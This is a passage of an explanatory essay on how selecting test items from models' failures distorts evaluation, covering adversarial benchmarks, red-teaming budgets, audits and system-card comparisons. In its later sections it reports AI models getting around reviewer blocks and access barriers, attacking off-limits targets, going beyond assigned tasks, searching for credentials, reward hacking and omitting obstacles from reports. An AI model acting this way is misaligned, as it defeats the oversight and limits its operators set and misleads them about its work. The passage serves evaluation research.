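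Bowman calls adversarial collection, which keeps only the items a specific system gets wrong, "unfixably broken" as a way of creating benchmarks. A benchmark should rank systems by ability, but a test built this way produces *ranking artifacts*, patterns predictable from how the test was made. The construction model scores zero, and similar models score low. Making a test harder also doesn't make it more representative of the task.

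Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that such a test also creates a bad incentive, because developers can climb the ranking with a model that is "different without being better". They could even avoid the construction model's training data on purpose. This works because the test contains the construction model's errors and none of the new errors that another model makes, which is how model B gets its advantage in the invented pool.

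They also object that the selection can remove whole skills from the test. If the construction model handles negation well, few items about negation will remain, and a later model that handles it badly will lose almost no points.

Phang and colleagues, who include Bowman, reach a milder conclusion. They think adversarial construction can be a viable way to make harder tests, as long as the items still cover the task well. They recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not judging the test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it. They also suggest filtering with a varied group of models, which might spread the penalty across them and make rankings more stable.

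The evidence favors Bowman when the ranking includes the single model used to build the test, or its relatives, but it is less decisive when the ranked models are unrelated to that model. Phang and colleagues found unstable rankings even after excluding models tested on items filtered against those same models, but the scores were close together, so noise could explain the instability. Bowman's objection to absolute scores holds in either case.

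The easiest remedy is to leave the model used to build the test out of the ranking, but related models are still penalized, as with the Grok models in M-GATE.

Choosing prompts with a panel of models reduces the penalty on each member and makes comparisons among members fairer, but it still gives models outside the panel an advantage. In a hypothetical case, five models have the failure probabilities of the invented pool and unrelated weaknesses, and an evaluator keeps the prompts that at least two of them fail in one run each. About 400 of the 10,000 prompts would qualify. Each panel member would fail about 18% of them on a fresh run, compared with 37% for a single construction model rerun on its own failures. A sixth model with the same overall failure rate but no connection to the panel would fail 6.8%.

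Real models share many weaknesses, so a panel from several companies will tend to find items that are also hard for models outside it. Ovcharov recommends such a panel for cleaning exams, although it leaves fewer questions. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that five accurate models provide less information than five independent ones would. Agreement among the models can also mean that the answer key is wrong, and Phang and colleagues note that a varied panel would still favor items on which human annotators disagree. A panel also doesn't restore questions on skills that all its members have mastered.

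Another approach is to adjust the scores afterward. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) measures each item's difficulty as its average error rate across a population of models. It then calculates the tested model's accuracy at each difficulty level and averages the results, weighting each level by its share of the original pool.

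This adjustment recovers the original accuracy only if the test's items at each level of difficulty are a fair sample of the pool's items at that level. Keeping only the items that one model failed violates this condition. Among items that are equally hard for models in general, it selects those that are especially hard for the construction model. The adjustment therefore removes the effect of general difficulty but not that model's additional penalty. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also warn that the models used to measure difficulty should predate the adversarial changes to the benchmark.

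Bowman recommends building hard tests slowly. Researchers would decide which skills and subjects matter, hire careful writers to cover them, and check every item thoroughly. They could still study a model's failures to learn which skills to include, without requiring that the model fail every item. Bowman and Dahl also think occasional competitions could be useful for comparing how hard it is to find valid failures in each system, although the systems would then face different items.

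A test built slowly this way gives no model a built-in penalty, but it can fill up with items that good models already pass. Bowman and Dahl estimate that reliably detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

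## Test sets searched or written separately for each model

M-GATE and Adversarial NLI each produced one test that every model could take. Some evaluators instead search for failures in each model separately. A person or program tries a prompt and uses the model's answer to decide what to try next, so each model gets its own set of items. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, often works this way. The result depends on how hard and how well the testers searched, as well as on the model.

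### The search loop

A search of this kind repeats a cycle:

1. Propose a prompt or a topic.
2. Run the model on it.
3. Score the answer, often with a second model as the judge.
4. Keep the prompt if the model failed, or use the result to revise it.
5. Stop when the budget runs out or the search has found enough failures.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditing tool that began at Anthropic, runs this cycle as a conversation. A researcher describes a scenario or behavior to test. According to Anthropic, an auditor model then plans and interacts with the tested model, and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

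*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) searched for difficult topics instead of single prompts. In each round, GPT-4 proposed five topics, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution, and the program dropped any whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 500,000 views. GPT-4 then wrote 50 questions per topic using Wikipedia, and a candidate model answered them without it. GPT-4 received the candidate's accuracy on each topic before proposing the next five. A full search took eight rounds and cost about $15.

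Li and colleagues wanted tests that were hard and that spread models apart, so they defined two measures over a group of models:

difficulty = 1 − accuracy of the best model

separability = average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean

A third measure, novelty, is high when the models rank differently than their scores on older benchmarks would predict. The search used only the candidate's accuracy, because the three measures require answers from every model. At the end, the program added novelty, difficulty and ten times separability for each topic, chose the topic with the highest total, and wrote a larger set of questions on it.

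In history, economics and science, the best model's error rate averaged 41% on the AutoBencher sets and 19% on comparable parts of MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge. When GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing the candidate's accuracy, the average was 20%, so nearly all of the added difficulty came from the feedback. Separability rose by about one percentage point in each of the three subjects. The method didn't work on multilingual questions, where the best model's error rate was 11%, compared with 61% on the older test.

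Some models' rankings also changed. Google's Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 on the older economics tests but came 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production. Part of this drop may be chance, because the program favored topics with unusual rankings, and the models' accuracies in economics were only about three points from their mean on average. Human checkers also found errors in about 5% of the questions, and a search for low accuracy will tend to favor topics with more wrong answer keys.

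Each search used a single model as the candidate, and every model was then evaluated on the finished test. The candidate's score therefore carries the usual penalty for a model used to build the test. To examine several models separately, an evaluator would repeat the search with each one as the candidate.

### Yield and budget

Since the recorded failure rate on saved failures is always 100%, the useful result of a search is its *yield*, the failures it finds within a given budget. Suppose that each attempt makes the model fail with probability q, independently of the others. Then:

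chance of at least one failure in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt (q) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A tester who makes 1,000 attempts on the first model and 100 on the second will get about 63% for both, although the second is ten times as likely to fail on any one attempt. Equal budgets prevent this mistake, but the choice of budget still matters. The second and third models are 55 points apart after 10 attempts and almost level after 1,000, so it is better to report the yield at several budgets.

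Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published results that compared methods using different numbers of responses. Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a method got the model to fulfill. One study reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. But for its own method it picked the best of 392 responses to each request, while for the rival it used only one. If each response had just a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses would include at least one success 98% of the time.

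Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no attack method, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the apparent success of such methods may come from repetition.

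A model's average failure rate on single attempts isn't enough to predict the yield. In an invented example, two models each fulfill 20% of harmful requests on a first attempt. One always fulfills the same fifth of the requests and never the others, while the other has a one-in-five chance of fulfilling any request on each attempt. After 49 attempts at every request, the first model has still fulfilled only 20% of the requests, while the second has fulfilled nearly all of them at least once.

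Stopping rules matter for the same reason. Some searches stop after finding a set number of failures, so every model ends up with the same number of saved items and only the number of attempts differs. To find 50 failures, a tester needs about 5,000 attempts if q is 1% and 500 if q is 10%. Anyone who sees only the two sets of 50 can't tell which model was harder to break. Evaluators therefore need to publish the total number of attempts, including the unsuccessful ones.

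### A search for rewordings that cause errors

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, measured how the failure rate changed during a search. They took 241 multiple-choice questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered correctly and looked for rewordings that would make it answer wrongly. A program wrote rewordings, discarded those that seemed to change the task, and used a formula fitted to earlier questions to estimate the risk of each from the model's internal activity. It kept the four riskiest rewordings of each question, wrote up to six variants of each, and repeated this for three rounds. It also set aside two low-risk rewordings per question as controls.

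| Group | Rewordings | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk controls | 482 | 2.5% |
| Riskiest before the first round | 964 | 12.6% |
| After round 1 | 964 | 15.7% |
| After round 2 | 964 | 18.0% |
| After round 3 | 964 | 20.0% |

The 7.5-point rise over the three rounds is larger than chance would explain, though the last round's increase alone might be chance. The search never used the model's answers to the rewordings, so lucky or unlucky runs don't distort these rates as they do an ordinary screening result.

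Hu and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often a reworded question makes the model fail, because they deliberately selected for both high and low risk. The eightfold difference between the final group and the controls is a difference between two extremes. When they tested the same model on other questions, using six published kinds of rewording and without selecting by risk, it failed 8.1% of the time. An automatic check decided whether each reworded question in the search kept its meaning, so some of the failures may come from questions whose right answer had changed.

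### Comparing red-teaming results and automated audits

One search can be more skillful than another with the same number of attempts. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to audit coding agents for reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible task. They ran 20 audits for almost every combination of models and conditions, and judges scored each audit from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more reward hacking. Grok 4.5 averaged 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol audited it and 4.8 when another copy of Grok 4.5 did.

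The information given to the auditor made as much difference, even though the tested model stayed the same. Grok's score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when GPT-5.6 could read a summary of a related benchmark and examples of Grok's behavior on it, and the summary alone produced most of that increase. The score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the Grok auditor received a real codebase to draw on.

The ranking of the models can change too. When GPT-5.6 audited them for sycophancy, which here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user, DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse than Grok (5.7 against 3.4). With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0, although the second difference could be due to chance. Slater and colleagues suggest trying several auditors in a pilot study before relying on one.

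According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits. But a very strong auditor can make models hard to compare. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) audited small models in Norwegian. Their strongest auditor, a GPT-5 model, pushed even the safe models toward failing scores and nearly erased the differences between models. The same thing happens in the right-hand column of the table of attempts, where two quite different models both fail almost every time.

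Gautam and colleagues also measured how much each part of the audit affected the scores. They used partial η², the share of the variation that one factor explains after setting aside the variation explained by the others. With smaller auditors, partial η² was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These shares can add up to more than 1. Gautam and colleagues conclude that two scores are comparable only if the scenarios, scoring rules, auditor, judge, sampling settings and number of reruns are the same.

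Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because its errors may differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each misbehave half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If the judge misses more violations by one model and raises more false alarms about the other, the measured rates can be 46% and 60%. False alarms also accumulate over a long search. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of at least one recorded failure in 100 attempts.

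Testers can also easily overstate the sample size. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an adaptive campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. The formula for repeated attempts then applies to whole campaigns, with q as the chance that one campaign succeeds.

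Kaur also works out how much we learn when a campaign finds nothing. Let q₁ be the chance that it finds a failure in a model with unacceptable risk, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in a model with acceptable risk. An unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the odds fall to a ninth. If q₀ is 85% instead, they fall by only a third, because the campaign usually finds something in acceptable models too. A high q₁ is therefore not enough to make an unsuccessful search informative. Evaluators can estimate q₁ by running the same campaign on a model known to have the problem, but Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports this.

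### The cross-test table

After searching for test items separately for each model, evaluators can compare the models on the same items by giving each one the items found against all the others. The results form a cross-test table.

Suppose models A and B each have 1,000 hard prompts in the invented pool, and half of A's are also hard for B. Model C has 2,000 hard prompts, unrelated to theirs, so its overall failure rate is 11.6%, compared with 6.8% for A and B. An evaluator runs each model once through the pool, saves the prompts it failed as a separate set, and then runs all three models again on all three sets.

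| Items found against | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | C's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.3% | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| B | 20.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% |
| C | 6.8% | 6.8% | 43.4% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows each model's result on the items found against it. The penalty on a construction model makes these numbers the highest in their rows, so comparing them with the other numbers in the row is unfair. They also can't be used to rank the models, since each number comes from different items.

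The gap between the diagonal and the rest of the row still shows how far the failures carry over to other models. If every model does badly on a set, the search may have found a common weakness, or it may have picked out items with wrong answer keys. If only the searched model does badly, the weakness is probably specific to that model.

To compare two models, we can use the two cells in which each takes the other's items. C fails 11.6% of A's items, and A fails 6.8% of C's. These match their overall failure rates because their weaknesses are unrelated, but even when weaknesses overlap, the ratio between the two cells equals the ratio of the overall failure rates. By the formula for a second model, C's rate on A's items is E[pA × pC] / E[pA], and A's rate on C's items is E[pA × pC] / E[pC]. Dividing the first by the second gives E[pC] / E[pA].

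This result holds only if the evaluator screens the same pool once with each model and keeps every failure. The evaluator can then get the same ratio more directly from the number of failures found, about 1,160 for C and 680 for A. Adaptive searches usually have no common pool, and one may be more thorough than another, so for them the pair of cells is only a rough guide. Each row should include the number of items and attempts behind it, since finding five items in 10,000 attempts means something very different from finding 500.

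### When to use an equal-budget search

Attackers search for weaknesses, so searching is the right way to measure how well a model resists them. If testers put the same effort into two models and are about as skilled as likely attackers, the model in which they find more failures is easier to break. The search doesn't establish the worst possible behavior, because a better searcher might find more. A developer who only wants to know whether a model can misbehave in some way needs one reproducible example and doesn't have to compare the effort spent on different models.

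An equal-budget search is the wrong measure of how often a model will fail in ordinary use. In another invented example, one model fails on one ordinary prompt in 100, and a second fails on one in 10,000. The first model's failures have no pattern that an adaptive search could use to find more of them. The second model's failures all concern a single narrow topic, so a search that finds this topic can collect failures quickly. The second model would look worse, although it fails a hundredth as often in ordinary use.

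## Measuring a new version on an older version's failures

Once a model is in use, users flag some of its bad answers and monitoring software picks out others. Developers often save these cases and score the next version on them, much as software engineers retest old bugs to make sure they haven't come back. This is a good way to check known faults, but it can greatly overstate how much the new version has improved.

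Suppose that, in the invented pool, a successor fails 20% of the 680 prompts that the older model failed in its screening run. Compared with that run, the failure rate has fallen 80 points, from 100% to 20%. But the older model would fail only 37.3% of the same prompts on a fresh run, so the successor is only about 17 points better on them. Rerunning the older model would have produced the other 63 points of apparent improvement.

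### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks test whether models respond safely in difficult conversations about subjects such as self-harm, harassment and violence. The company reports the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI introduced the benchmarks with ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, because recent models were close to perfect on its standard test. The conversations are in several languages and usually have many turns. A language model grades the answers, and the score is the share that don't break OpenAI's policies.

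At that stage, OpenAI described the conversations as challenging and representative of production data, meaning real use. In the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI said it had built the set around cases where its existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses", and warned that the error rates did not represent average production traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats both statements, as do the cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

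These descriptions don't name the existing models that supplied the failures. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI does name one for a different test, which uses over 600 prompts on gender stereotypes that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. Readers can therefore expect GPT-4o-mini to score poorly on that test, but they can't tell which models start at a disadvantage on the Production Benchmarks.

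OpenAI compares new models with different older models from card to card. It compared GPT-5 with o3 and GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, and GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes four generations. The table shows five of the card's nine categories, and higher scores are safer.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 70.6% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
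| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Violence | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |

GPT-5.1 has the lowest score in seven of the nine categories. The average across categories rises from 89.3% for GPT-5.1 to 93.7% for GPT-5.2, then is 93.6% for GPT-5.4 and 91.8% for GPT-5.5. We would expect a single jump like this if many of the failures came from GPT-5.1, but also if GPT-5.2 was a safer model. The original set is older than GPT-5.1, which favors the second explanation. However, OpenAI says its datasets change over time, so it may have added later failures.

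The scores are high for a collection of failures. One reason may be that an answer can be safe but less than ideal, so some of the original answers might also have passed the safety check.

The benchmark results are still far worse than the results in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the benchmark's harassment cases. On a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's responses would break the harassment policy, a rate roughly 300 times lower.

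In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra matches or outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety evaluations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, still has a section of evaluations with challenging prompts.

### Four sources of apparent progress

A successor can score better on old failures because of *regression to the mean*, which accounts for 63 of the 80 points in the invented example. OpenAI's tables avoid most of this error because they report new scores for the older models instead of counting every saved case as a failure.

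The danger is greater in a test that OpenAI builds from ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error. One of the test's two measures for GPT-6 Astra is how often the model repeats the flagged error. The original answers all contained that error, so their rate is 100% by construction. The same model would probably score below 100% on a second try. The other measure counts any factual error, so a model can't improve on it by replacing one mistake with another.

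The successor may also have undergone *real repair*. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary use. For example, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. In early tests on live traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The fixed set alone would have been weaker evidence because OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a training signal.

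That raises the possibility of *training on the same or similar items*. Saved failures are useful training material, and a model can learn to handle them without getting better at related cases. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reported two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Both tests came from the same data as the training examples, and OpenAI warned that they didn't measure how well the model would resist new attacks. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had dropped both tests because recent models had saturated them.

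Finally, scores can move because of *changes in the grader* or the software around it. HealthBench, a test made of 5,000 health conversations, isn't a collection of old failures, but it shows how large this effect can be. GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% in its own card. For the next card, OpenAI updated its implementation of the test and recalculated the older scores. GPT-5.4 now got 55.7% before an adjustment for length, and GPT-5.5 got 58.4%. Someone comparing the two published cards would conclude that GPT-5.5 was about four points worse than GPT-5.4, when it was almost three points better under the same conditions. (GPT-5.4's answers were also about a third shorter in the second card, so the grader may not explain the whole change.)

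The drop in GPT-5.5's hate score also came from a grading problem. OpenAI traced it to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations. OpenAI investigated because the score had fallen. A grading error that raised a score would be less likely to prompt an investigation.

### New failures on items the older version passed

A test made only of the older model's failures leaves out everything the older model got right, so it can't show where the successor has become worse. In the invented pool, the older model passed 9,320 prompts in the screening run and would fail about 426 of them (4.6%) on a fresh run. On the 680 kept prompts, the successor has about 136 failures to the older model's 254, a drop of 118, or 17 percentage points. If the successor's failure rate on the other 9,320 is 5.8%, a rise of 1.3 points, it has about 118 more failures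 there, and its overall failure rate is still 6.8%.

A decline on such a test is more informative than a gain, because choosing items the older model failed favors the newer one. On the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5's faster version scored significantly worse than GPT-4o in the categories of threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI reviewed the sexual exploitation cases by hand and judged that the outputs broke its policy but were low in severity.

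To find new failures, evaluators need to keep running tests that earlier models passed. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an outside evaluator, describes a failure found this way, on requests for help evading biological screening. With OpenAI's separate safety classifiers switched off, earlier test versions such as GPT-6 Astra had refused these requests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. A test built from GPT-6 Astra's failures would have left these requests out.

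After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. By then the requests were known failures, so the perfect score shows that OpenAI fixed the reported problem, but it is weaker evidence that the variant would refuse similar requests SecureBio hadn't tried.

A successor can also match the older model on most tests but get worse in one respect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays from OpenAI's November card that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

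### Rerunning, holding back and refreshing

The easiest remedy is to rerun the old model alongside the new one, with the same items, grader and software. This removes regression to the mean from the comparison, and any change in the grader affects both models. The rerun should use the exact version that produced the failures. OpenAI's tables use the latest versions of its older models, which may have changed since launch.

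Rerunning the older model doesn't remove its disadvantage, because the items were still chosen from its failures. In the invented pool, a successor with unrelated weaknesses would still seem about 30 points better even if it were no better overall.

To check for narrow training, developers can hold back a random part of the failures from training. The successor's 20% failure rate could be an average of 10% on the half used in training and 30% on the half held back. Then only about 7 of the 17 points would carry over to the held-back failures. Near-copies of an item need to stay in the same half, or the successor will be tested on items that closely match ones it was trained on.

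OpenAI did something similar with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model despite its safety training. It used attacker models to write a fixed set of prompts against past GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 refused 11.5% of the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%, and Astra refused 97.3%.

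As OpenAI points out, the older models' low scores are partly a result of the selection. But training against familiar attackers can't fully explain Astra's score. Even if Astra refused every prompt from those attackers, it must have refused at least 94.6% of the other half to reach 97.3% overall. For cybersecurity prompts, where it scored 91.5%, the equivalent minimum is 83%. These figures don't measure resistance to attacks designed for Astra, because all the prompts targeted older models.

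Developers can also refresh the set with the new version's failures. Ideally they search the same pool for each version's failures with equal effort, then run both versions on both sets. This produces the cross-test table for two versions of one model. They should also keep the old set, since scores on a changed set aren't comparable with earlier ones.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company tested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new automated searches. OpenAI found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks. The new searches found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

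### Tests built after training

Another way to rule out training on the test items is to write them after training ends. OpenAI did this for two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra respects restrictions while doing office work. In one, an automated reviewer has just blocked an action as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In the other, the model meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

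Later that month, OpenAI ran slightly updated versions of several of its alignment tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the automated-reviewer test rose from 5% to 7.3%, while Astra's stayed at zero, so the comparison between them barely changed. But a successor with a rate of 6% would have looked worse than Sol using the old figure and better using the new one.

A test written after a new model is trained can still be selected using older models' failures, because its designers may choose a scenario in which those models are known to misbehave. OpenAI developed one such test after an incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, were central. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and added a second target that the model was not supposed to attack, located in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial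 attack on this target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

OpenAI didn't build training exercises to match this test, although it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. It cautions that zero attacks here doesn't prove Astra would respect every limit in real use. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute in the same card support this caution. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its assignment with malicious actions, such as trying to get harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

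### Adding a representative sample

None of these tests measures how often a model fails in ordinary work. Measuring that requires a sample that doesn't depend on past failures. OpenAI began including such a sample with GPT-5.4. It takes conversations from the previous model's traffic, removes identifying details, has the new model rewrite the final response and grades the results automatically. The method has its own biases. When OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to regenerate GPT-5.4's own responses, the estimated failure rates differed from those in the model's actual traffic. The earlier turns of each conversation also reflect the old model's behavior, so the sample can miss problems that the new model would create over several turns.

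OpenAI applied the method to GPT-6 Astra using 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the final turn. A language model simulated outside tools' responses, and a monitor rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

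GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at level 3 (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). Neither received a level 4 flag. The difference in level 3 flags is too large to be chance. Regression to the mean and a change in the grader can't explain it either, because both models ran on the same tasks with the same monitor. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%.

The simulation was not perfectly realistic. A judge comparing simulated runs with the originals mistook Astra's for the real ones 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model did, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, since outside users give its models different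 work.

In the simulation, the monitor also flagged Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, although Astra received fewer flags in total. A test set made up of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could easily have missed this increase. Detecting changes in rare behavior through simulation takes a large sample. With 1,000 tasks instead of 54,218, OpenAI could have expected only one or two level 3 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol, and one or none for Astra.

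## Estimating the overall failure rate from a selected test

An evaluator can often estimate a model's overall failure rate from the records of the screening run, but not from the saved failures alone. In the invented pool, the model failed on 680 of 10,000 prompts during screening. If the pool is a random sample of real use, 6.8% is an unbiased estimate of the model's overall failure rate, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Selection doesn't affect this count because the evaluator ran every prompt before discarding any.

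To estimate the overall failure rate, the evaluator needs to record the total number of attempts, not just the number of prompts. If each of 10,000 prompts is run 20 times and kept after at least one failure, about 3,990 prompts are kept. That 39.9% is the share of prompts that failed at least once. The overall failure rate is about 13,600 failures divided by 200,000 attempts, or 6.8%. Failures caused by wrong answer keys also count toward the estimate. If 2% of the prompts have wrong keys, a single screening run records about 866 failures, and the estimate is 8.7% until reviewers correct the keys.

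### A successor's overall failure rate

The screening run measured only the construction model. To see what it can contribute to an estimate for a successor, let π be the share of the pool that the older model failed, which is also the average inclusion probability. Let r₁ be the successor's failure rate on those prompts and r₀ its failure rate on the prompts that the older model passed. Every prompt belongs to one group or the other, so:

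overall failure rate = π × r₁ + (1 − π) × r₀

Suppose again that the successor fails 20% of the old failures. With π at 0.068, the first term is 1.4%. A test that contains only old failures, as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks largely do, measures r₁ and leaves r₀ unknown. The overall failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.4%, if r₀ is zero, to 94.6%, if r₀ is 100%. Rerunning the 680 prompts won't narrow that range. If we assume that the successor does no worse than the older model on the old passes, where the older model would fail about 4.6% of the time on a fresh run, the overall rate is at most 5.6%. But this assumption excludes the new failures that the evaluator most needs to know about.

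A modest sample of the old passes is much more useful. If the evaluator draws 500 of them at random and the successor fails five, r₀ is about 1% and the overall rate is about 0.068 × 20% + 0.932 × 1%, or 2.3%. The 95% interval for five failures in 500 runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, which puts the overall rate between about 1.7% and 3.5%. Uncertainty about r₁ adds little to this range because the old failures are a small part of the pool. A successor that fails 20% of the old failures but is no better overall would fail about 29 of the 500.

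The evaluator has used 1,180 runs, 680 on old failures and 500 on old passes. A simple random sample of 1,180 prompts from the whole pool would have been about as precise, because more than half of the runs went to a group that makes up less than 7% of the pool. The most precise split, called Neyman allocation, gives each group runs in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. Here that would be about 270 runs on old failures and 910 on old passes, and the interval would be about a fifth narrower. In practice, the evaluator has to guess the standard deviations from earlier results.

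### Weighting items by their inclusion probability

The same approach works for any number of groups, and even when every item has its own chance of selection. Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of item i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the model fails the item and 0 if it passes. For a pool of N items:

estimated overall failure rate = (1 / N) × the sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over the sampled items

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator (1952), a form of inverse-probability weighting. An item with a one-in-20 chance of selection gets a weight of 20, because it stands in for about 20 similar items. The estimate is unbiased because item i adds yᵢ / πᵢ with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds yᵢ on average.

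In an invented example, a quick check flags 100 of 1,000 items as risky. The evaluator samples each flagged item with probability 0.5 and each of the other 900 with probability 0.05.

| Group | Items | Sampled | Failures | Weight | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 45 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The raw failure rate is 21 out of 95, or 22%. The weighted estimate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

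The single unflagged failure supplies a third of that estimate. If the model had passed that item, the estimate would be 4%; with one more unflagged failure, it would be 8%. With one failure in 45 items, the 95% interval for the unflagged failure rate is about 0.1% to 12%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Weighting has removed the bias but left the estimate heavily dependent on one item. If that item's answer key is wrong, the error has raised the estimate from 4% to 6%.

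The evaluator must also define the groups before seeing the results used to measure them. Grouping items by their failures and then reusing those failures to measure the groups brings back the selection effect, which is why Zhang and colleagues used separate questions for choosing and scoring.

### Active testing

Evaluators can also choose items one at a time, using each result to decide what to sample next. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method for cases where the model's answers are easy to get but an expert has to supply the correct ones. A second model, called the surrogate, estimates how wrong the tested model is likely to be on each remaining item. The evaluator then draws the next item at random, giving items with larger expected errors a higher chance of selection. Once the expert has labeled it, the evaluator can retrain the surrogate and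 draw again.

The Horvitz–Thompson weights don't fit this procedure directly, because no item can come up twice and the probabilities change after every draw. Kossen and colleagues use a correction that Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth had devised for training data. If the pool has N items, the expert labels M of them, and the item in draw m had probability qₘ of being the one drawn, its weight is:

vₘ = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1)

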